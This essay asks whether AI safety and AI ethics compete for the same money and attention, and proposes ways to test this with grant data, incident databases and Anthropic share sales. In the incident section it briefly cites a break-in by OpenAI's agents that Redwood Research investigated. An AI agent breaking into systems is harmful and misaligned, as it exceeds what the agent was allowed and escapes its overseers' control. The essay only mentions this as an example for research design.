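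The coalition's five programmes cover shared policy, AI systems built to its principles, cooperation among countries other than the US and China, campaign messages and markets. None is specifically about discrimination or extinction. Partners this varied agree most easily on the power of the companies, and a strong commitment to fighting racial bias might be hard to keep in a movement that also wants to attract Bannon's supporters. The alliance can therefore help AI ethics on labour and corporate power while doing little about bias.

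A lawsuit from late 2026 shows how a joint campaign can lean towards one cause. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that four groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models. Three of the groups, Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, had signed the declaration. The complaint relies on the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioweapons and human extinction. Heat Initiative's chief executive spoke instead about chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide. A freeze would delay harm to children from future models, but it would not obviously fix the chatbots they use now.

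Team Human, a campaign that more than 60 online creators launched on 3 October, has a similar imbalance. It calls for an international agreement to slow down AI, and lists deepfakes, surveillance and effects on children among its reasons. The campaign may raise concern about present harms, but groups that work on deepfakes get no money from it unless viewers look for them.

### Losses in 2025

AI safety and AI ethics can also lose ground at the same time. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had rewritten its agreement with the outside researchers who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. The new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of them. It also dropped a request for tools to trace and label synthetic content, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias" and to economic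 competitiveness.

Safety and ethics could not both lose in a fixed pool that contained only the two of them, because whatever one lost the other would gain. The episode therefore contradicts this narrow version of the fixed-pool model, but it is compatible with a wider one, in which the pool is everything that NIST asked its partners to do and competitiveness could have taken the place of both. The episode also doesn't support the idea that interest in safety helps ethics, since a change of government caused both losses.

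The shared name may have made things worse. The Biden administration had used the word "safety" for an institute that worked on discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. Combining the two agendas had saved policymakers time, but it also gave politicians hostile to either one a reason to attack the whole institute. In February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and in the same speech he promised to keep American AI free from ideological bias.

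In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for research on interpretability and on the control of AI systems. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. By then, much of the safety agenda had survived as national security work, similar to what happened when the British institute changed its remit, but the work on fairness had not survived.

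Cuts to research grants also fell unevenly. From April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, cancelled more than a thousand grants that it said no longer fitted its priorities, such as work on diversity and misinformation. Those subjects are much closer to AI ethics than to AI safety. Safety researchers could also seek money from Coefficient Giving, which in 2023 had helped fund the foundation's programme on safe machine learning. Safety research could still lose indirectly if computer science departments that lost grants admitted fewer doctoral students in all fields.

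### When each camp discredits the other

Hostility between the camps could reduce support for both. An official who hears two sets of experts call each other deluded or callous may decide that neither deserves their time, whichever side wins the argument. Research on elections partly supports this. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (2007), a review of past research, found no reliable evidence that attacks win votes, and attacks tend to lower people's opinion of the attacker as well as of the target. Nobody has run a comparable test on safety and ethics groups.

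People who oppose both camps can use each camp's arguments against the other. Ethics critics called extinction risk a fantasy in 2023. By September 2026 Trump was dismissing warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump probably didn't take the idea from ethics critics such as Whittaker, but a senator who opposes all regulation can quote her. Likewise, an official who wants to drop work on bias can quote a safety researcher who ranks bias below human extinction.

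Groups that campaign together also inherit each other's opponents. People in Silicon Valley and the White House have accused the Future of Life Institute of "doomerism", and a union that signs its declaration may face the same accusation. An ethics group on good terms with a Republican state attorney general might reasonably decide that an alliance with the institute, or with Public Citizen, would do it more harm than good.

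## Predictions that tell the two models apart

The AI boom raises interest in everything about AI, so rising totals for both AI safety and AI ethics support neither model. ABC News' *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* described in August 2023 an increase in AI grants from both long-established foundations and technology billionaires. The billionaires mostly backed beneficial uses of AI, while foundations without technology fortunes tended to fund work on its dangers. Some of the programmes in the article date from 2021 and 2022, before the public quarrel about extinction began.

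Growth like this can hide real crowding-out. The table gives two invented histories, in millions of dollars, that end with the same figures.

| | Alarm takes money from ethics | Alarm brings money to ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics before | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of the AI boom | +5 | +0.5 |
| Effect of alarm about extinction | −3 | +1.5 |
| Ethics after | 12 | 12 |
| Safety before | 30 | 30 |
| Effect of the AI boom | +15 | +1.5 |
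| Effect of alarm about extinction | +15 | +28.5 |
| Safety after | 60 | 60 |

In both histories, ethics funding grows by 20% while its share of the combined money falls from 25% to about 17%, so a researcher can't tell them apart from yearly totals alone. The researcher would also need to know how much ethics would have received if the boom had come without the alarm, which nobody can observe. That amount is $15 million in the first history and $10.5 million in the second.

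The study of Google searches after spring 2023 tried to avoid this problem by adjusting for general interest in AI. That works only if alarm about extinction does not itself make people more interested in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists the premises of the distraction argument, including that talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it, and examines whether the talk really causes the increase. If it does, even in part, the adjustment removes the expanding-pie part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. For example, it would leave out a reader who is frightened by an article on extinction, becomes curious about AI in general and ends up reading about hiring software. Without the adjustment, the researcher credits the alarm with growth that the boom would have caused anyway. The true effect probably lies between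 the two estimates.

### Three sets of predictions

Krakovna's "two growing pies" are a third possibility, in which the causes have separate pools that do not interact. The table shows what should happen under each model if safety suddenly becomes more prominent, and if a funder then cuts its funding for safety.

| What to look at | Fixed pool | Expanding pie | Separate pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of ethics funding | Lower than it would otherwise have been | Higher than it would otherwise have been | Unchanged |
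| Ethics' share of AI money | Falls | Falls, unless ethics grows faster than safety | Falls |
| Funders that support both causes | Trim ethics to pay for safety | Raise both | Hardly exist, or keep separate budgets |
| Funders that support only ethics | Little change | Some give more | No change |
| Source of safety's new money | Ethics and other causes in the pool | People who gave to neither cause, some of whom later give to ethics | Safety donors' fortunes, or their other causes |
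| Budget deadlines | Ethics loses when boards set budgets and multi-year grants expire | Boards enlarge the AI budget and renew ethics grants | Nothing happens to ethics |
| A funder cuts safety | Ethics picks up some of the money | Ethics loses too, as interest in AI fades | No effect |

Ethics' share can fall in all three columns, so a falling share does not distinguish between them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the distraction argument as the claim that a focus on existential risk "diverts finite resources" from immediate harms. That claim is about the amount of resources ethics receives, and it is true only if ethics has less than it would otherwise have had.

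Each side's share of money and attention is relevant to a different complaint, that the richer side gets to define the problem for everyone else. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026), which compares research on algorithmic bias with research on robot rights, recommends regularly tracking publications, funding and policy citations for each theme. A similar record for safety and ethics would be valuable and could show that one side has many times as much money per paper, but it would not show whether the poorer side had lost anything to the richer one.

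For the last row of the table, the fixed-pool model predicts opposite effects depending on the kind of cut. If a shared funder loses interest in safety but keeps its budget, it has more money available for ethics. If a safety donor goes bankrupt, the money disappears, and the groups that relied on it start applying to other groups' funders. The second kind of cut happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the Future Fund, and groups linked to effective altruism had counted on its grants, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* If the two causes shared funders, ethics groups should have faced more competition for grants in 2023. This is hard to check because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse could also have affected funding.

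### Grants before and after May 2023

The most direct test of the claim about money would use a list of grants. Foundations publish many of their grants, and American private foundations must name grant recipients in their tax returns. A researcher would record the funder, recipient, date, amount and term of every AI grant from about 2019 to 2026, and spread each amount over the grant's term. The researcher would then compare ethics grants from funders that support both safety and ethics with ethics grants from funders that support only ethics, before and after the extinction statement of 30 May 2023.

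The boom should affect both shared funders and ethics-only funders, so the difference in how much their ethics grants grew is an estimate of the alarm's effect. Suppose all the ethics money in the first invented history came from shared funders, whose ethics grants rose from $10 million to $12 million. If ethics-only funders raised their grants by half over the same years, the shared funders would probably have reached $15 million without the alarm, and the $3 million shortfall is the estimated crowding-out. The method would understate any gain from spillover, because alarm that makes ethics-only funders more generous also raises the benchmark.

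The main threat to the analysis is how the researcher labels grants, because the labels determine which funders count as shared. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of the two fields. Ethics papers focus on bias, fairness, labour and the environment, and safety papers on catastrophic risk, robustness and hidden "backdoors" in models, but the fields overlap in the risks they study and the remedies they propose. The best solution is to add a third label for grants that serve both causes and run the whole analysis twice, counting those grants once as safety and once as ethics. If the result changes sign, the data cannot distinguish the two models.

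The largest pledges are the hardest to label. Humanity AI's priorities include workers and democracy, but also security risks in sectors such as climate and energy, according to Observer's *10 Major Foundations Pledge $500M to Keep A.I. Focused on Humanity* (2025). The same article describes NextLadder Ventures, a $1 billion initiative led by Bill Gates, Steve Ballmer and Charles Koch to provide AI tools to frontline workers and people at risk of losing their jobs or homes. A researcher who counted NextLadder as ethics funding because it concerns jobs would add $1 billion to Humanity AI's $500 million, tripling the total, though none of the added money would go to people who audit algorithms. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund for Humanity AI, so a researcher who found the manager's name on a grant would have to find out which foundation's money it was.

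There are also few funders that support both fields. Packard is the clearest case from 2023, and one board's decision could determine the whole result. The design will be much more informative once it includes several years of OpenAI Foundation grants.

### AI incidents

Comparing the weeks just before and after an incident removes most of the effect of the boom, which builds up over years. The most useful incidents would make people worry about losing control of AI and have nothing to do with bias, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents that Redwood Research investigated. If coverage of bias and small donations to ethics groups dip after many such incidents, that is evidence for a fixed pool, while a rise favours the expanding pie. The method doesn't work for foundation grants, which change too slowly.

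The researcher needs a dated list of incidents, and the obvious source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit reports. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The main threat to the design is that most incidents enter the database because journalists wrote about them. A study that used it to test whether incidents attract attention would be using incidents selected largely by the attention they attracted.

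*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how a harm gets into an incident database. Somebody must detect the harm and recognise it as a failure of AI, and a record must then survive and reach a person who reports it. An American chatbot that produces something shocking passes these stages within days, but a case of algorithmic bias that comes to light through a lawsuit often gets held up. The database will therefore contain too few of the slow, systemic harms that ethics groups work on. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that such databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

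Counting the reports attached to each incident does not solve the problem, because, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns, that number does not accurately measure how much coverage an incident received. Incidents can also be hard to date. Databases usually record when an incident was reported, which can be days or months after it happened. That is the right date for a study of attention, since people can't react to news they haven't heard, but some incidents become public in stages and have no single date. Reports that companies must file by law, like those under California's 2025 act, would depend less on editors, but they would help only if officials published them with dates.

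### Rejected applicants

Foundations rarely explain rejections, so a survey asking applicants whether a safety project took their place would mostly collect guesses, and the most aggrieved would be the most likely to reply. Applicants can more reliably report where else they applied, whether another funder paid for the project, and whether they had to drop it. If most rejected ethics projects found money elsewhere within a year, losses at a single foundation matter less than they seem to.

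The funder's own ranking is more revealing than the survey. Suppose a foundation scores 50 AI proposals on one list and funds the top 20, eight of which are about safety. Without those eight, the next eight proposals on the list would be funded. If three of them are about ethics, ethics lost three grants to safety. A foundation could do this calculation in an afternoon and publish the result without naming any applicant.

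The calculation could mislead because it assumes that the foundation would still have funded 20 projects without the safety proposals. If those proposals persuaded the board to open an AI programme, the foundation would otherwise have funded no ethics projects either. The calculation therefore gives the largest loss that safety could have caused at that foundation, and it cannot detect a gain. Board papers on how the programme came to exist would help check the assumption.

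### Officials' meetings

British government departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations and briefly state the purpose of each meeting. A researcher could sort several years of one minister's meetings into AI safety, AI ethics, AI companies and everything else, then check whether extra meetings with safety groups replaced meetings with ethics groups or meetings on other subjects, such as broadband.

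Meeting lists could also test whether talk of existential risk lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, which is another premise of the distraction argument as *Examining Popular Arguments* sets it out. If executives' share of AI meetings jumped after May 2023 and ethics groups had fewer meetings, that would support the critics, but it would not show that safety groups and ethics groups were competing with each other. The paper points out that executives are prominent in the debate but not alone in it.

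The main weakness of the lists is that they record only the meetings that took place. They leave out groups that asked for a meeting and did not get one, and most of the work that junior officials do. Campaign groups could fill part of the gap by recording their requests and the replies, including refusals. The entries can also be vague, since "To discuss artificial intelligence" may describe an hour on pathogens or an hour on welfare fraud software. Comparing different ministers in the same post would also mislead, because their interests differ, so the comparison should follow one minister over time.

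### The test of spring 2027

None of these designs has a precise starting date set in advance for reasons unrelated to the argument. Anthropic's share sales come close, because many of its employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

The money will arrive gradually. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on listing day and may sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that they must schedule sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. The largest release covers up to three billion shares, including those of other insiders. It comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, according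 to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The 180th day is 17 May 2027, counting from 18 November, when Anthropic priced the offering. The founders may transfer up to 29% of their locked shares when that release happens but must generally hold the rest until late 2027.

The employees' money will probably favour AI safety over AI ethics, as interviews summarised by UA.News suggest. Transformer expects evaluators of AI models, alignment researchers, global health charities and political campaigns to benefit. Nobody has suggested that a large part of the money will fund work on bias.

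This tests the effect of safety money rather than alarm. The first employee gift to a safety group will refute the strictest version of the fixed-pool model, in which nothing can enlarge the total. It is still unclear how current funders of AI ethics will respond. Ford or MacArthur may leave AI to the new donors, and safety groups may spend part of their new income on publicity, which would draw more attention to safety.

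To make the test fair, somebody should fix the list of ethics groups before the money moves. It could include the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR, Data & Society and the AI Now Institute. The measure would be the change in their combined income between 2025 and 2028, set against the same change for groups that the same foundations support for civil rights or labour work unrelated to AI. The predictions are then:

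- **Fixed pool:** the ethics groups fall behind the comparison groups by more than ten percentage points, and most of the loss occurs where foundations that also fund safety decline to renew grants.
- **Expanding pie:** the ethics groups pull ahead by more than ten points, and some of the gain comes from people whose first AI gift went to safety.
- **Separate pools:** the gap stays within ten points in either direction, and the two causes have almost no donors in common.

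The ten-point threshold is arbitrary, but it has to be large. If the listed groups took in $20 million in 2025, one extra grant of $2 million would reach the threshold. The result should therefore also hold with the largest grant left out.

The base year is 2025 because some of the money has already moved. Anthropic employees donated shares in August 2026, and the company booked a $2 billion expense to match them, according to a prospectus footnote reported in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. At the company's matching rates, the gifts and the match together totaled between $2.7 billion and $4 billion. Other donors have also acted in anticipation. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, reasoned that if a lot of money was about to reach the charities he supported, his own donations would do more good before it arrived.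 If many small donors thought the same, giving to safety would rise before the test began and dip afterwards.

The size of the shock is uncertain as well. Anthropic's shares had fallen below the offering price by 24 November, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The share price may also affect the budgets of Ford and Omidyar Network, if they still hold their Anthropic shares. Choosing comparison groups with the same funders removes much of this problem.

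Humanity AI may also announce the awards from its open call around the time the restrictions end. Ethics groups would then gain in 2027 for reasons unrelated to Anthropic, so the analysis should be run with and without those grants. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund should also be counted separately, because it may pay people whom AI has harmed (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*).

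Refused donations could also distort the result. METR, which evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down gifts to protect its impartiality. Ethics groups that criticise the industry may do the same. Their income would then stay flat even if Anthropic's staff were eager to support them, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the two causes appeal to different people. To avoid this error, the groups would need to record the offers they decline.

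The answer will take time because American charities can delay filing their tax returns until more than ten months after the year ends. The returns for 2028 will not all be available until late 2029.

### Evidence against each model

Supporters of either model can easily explain away an unfavorable result. If ethics loses nothing as safety grows, a believer in the fixed pool can say that the money came from other causes, such as malaria nets. That may be true, but it abandons the 2023 complaint that work on the present harms of AI would lose out. If funders that support both fields greatly increased their safety grants, and their ethics grants still grew at least as fast as those of funders that support only ethics, that would be strong evidence against a fixed pool of AI money. It would not be evidence against a fixed pool of ministers' time.

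If no gain appears, a supporter of the expanding pie model can say that concern needs longer to spread, so the test needs an end date. By the end of 2028, people who first donated to AI safety in 2023 will have had more than five years to take an interest in algorithmic bias. If donor lists show that almost none of them has donated to work on it, and ethics groups have not gained donations from anyone else either, the expanding pie model will have failed for donations.

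The model of separate pools is the easiest to refute for a particular funder. Minutes showing that the OpenAI Foundation's board moved money from its programme for workers to model safety would refute it for that foundation, although a single transfer would not show how common such decisions are.
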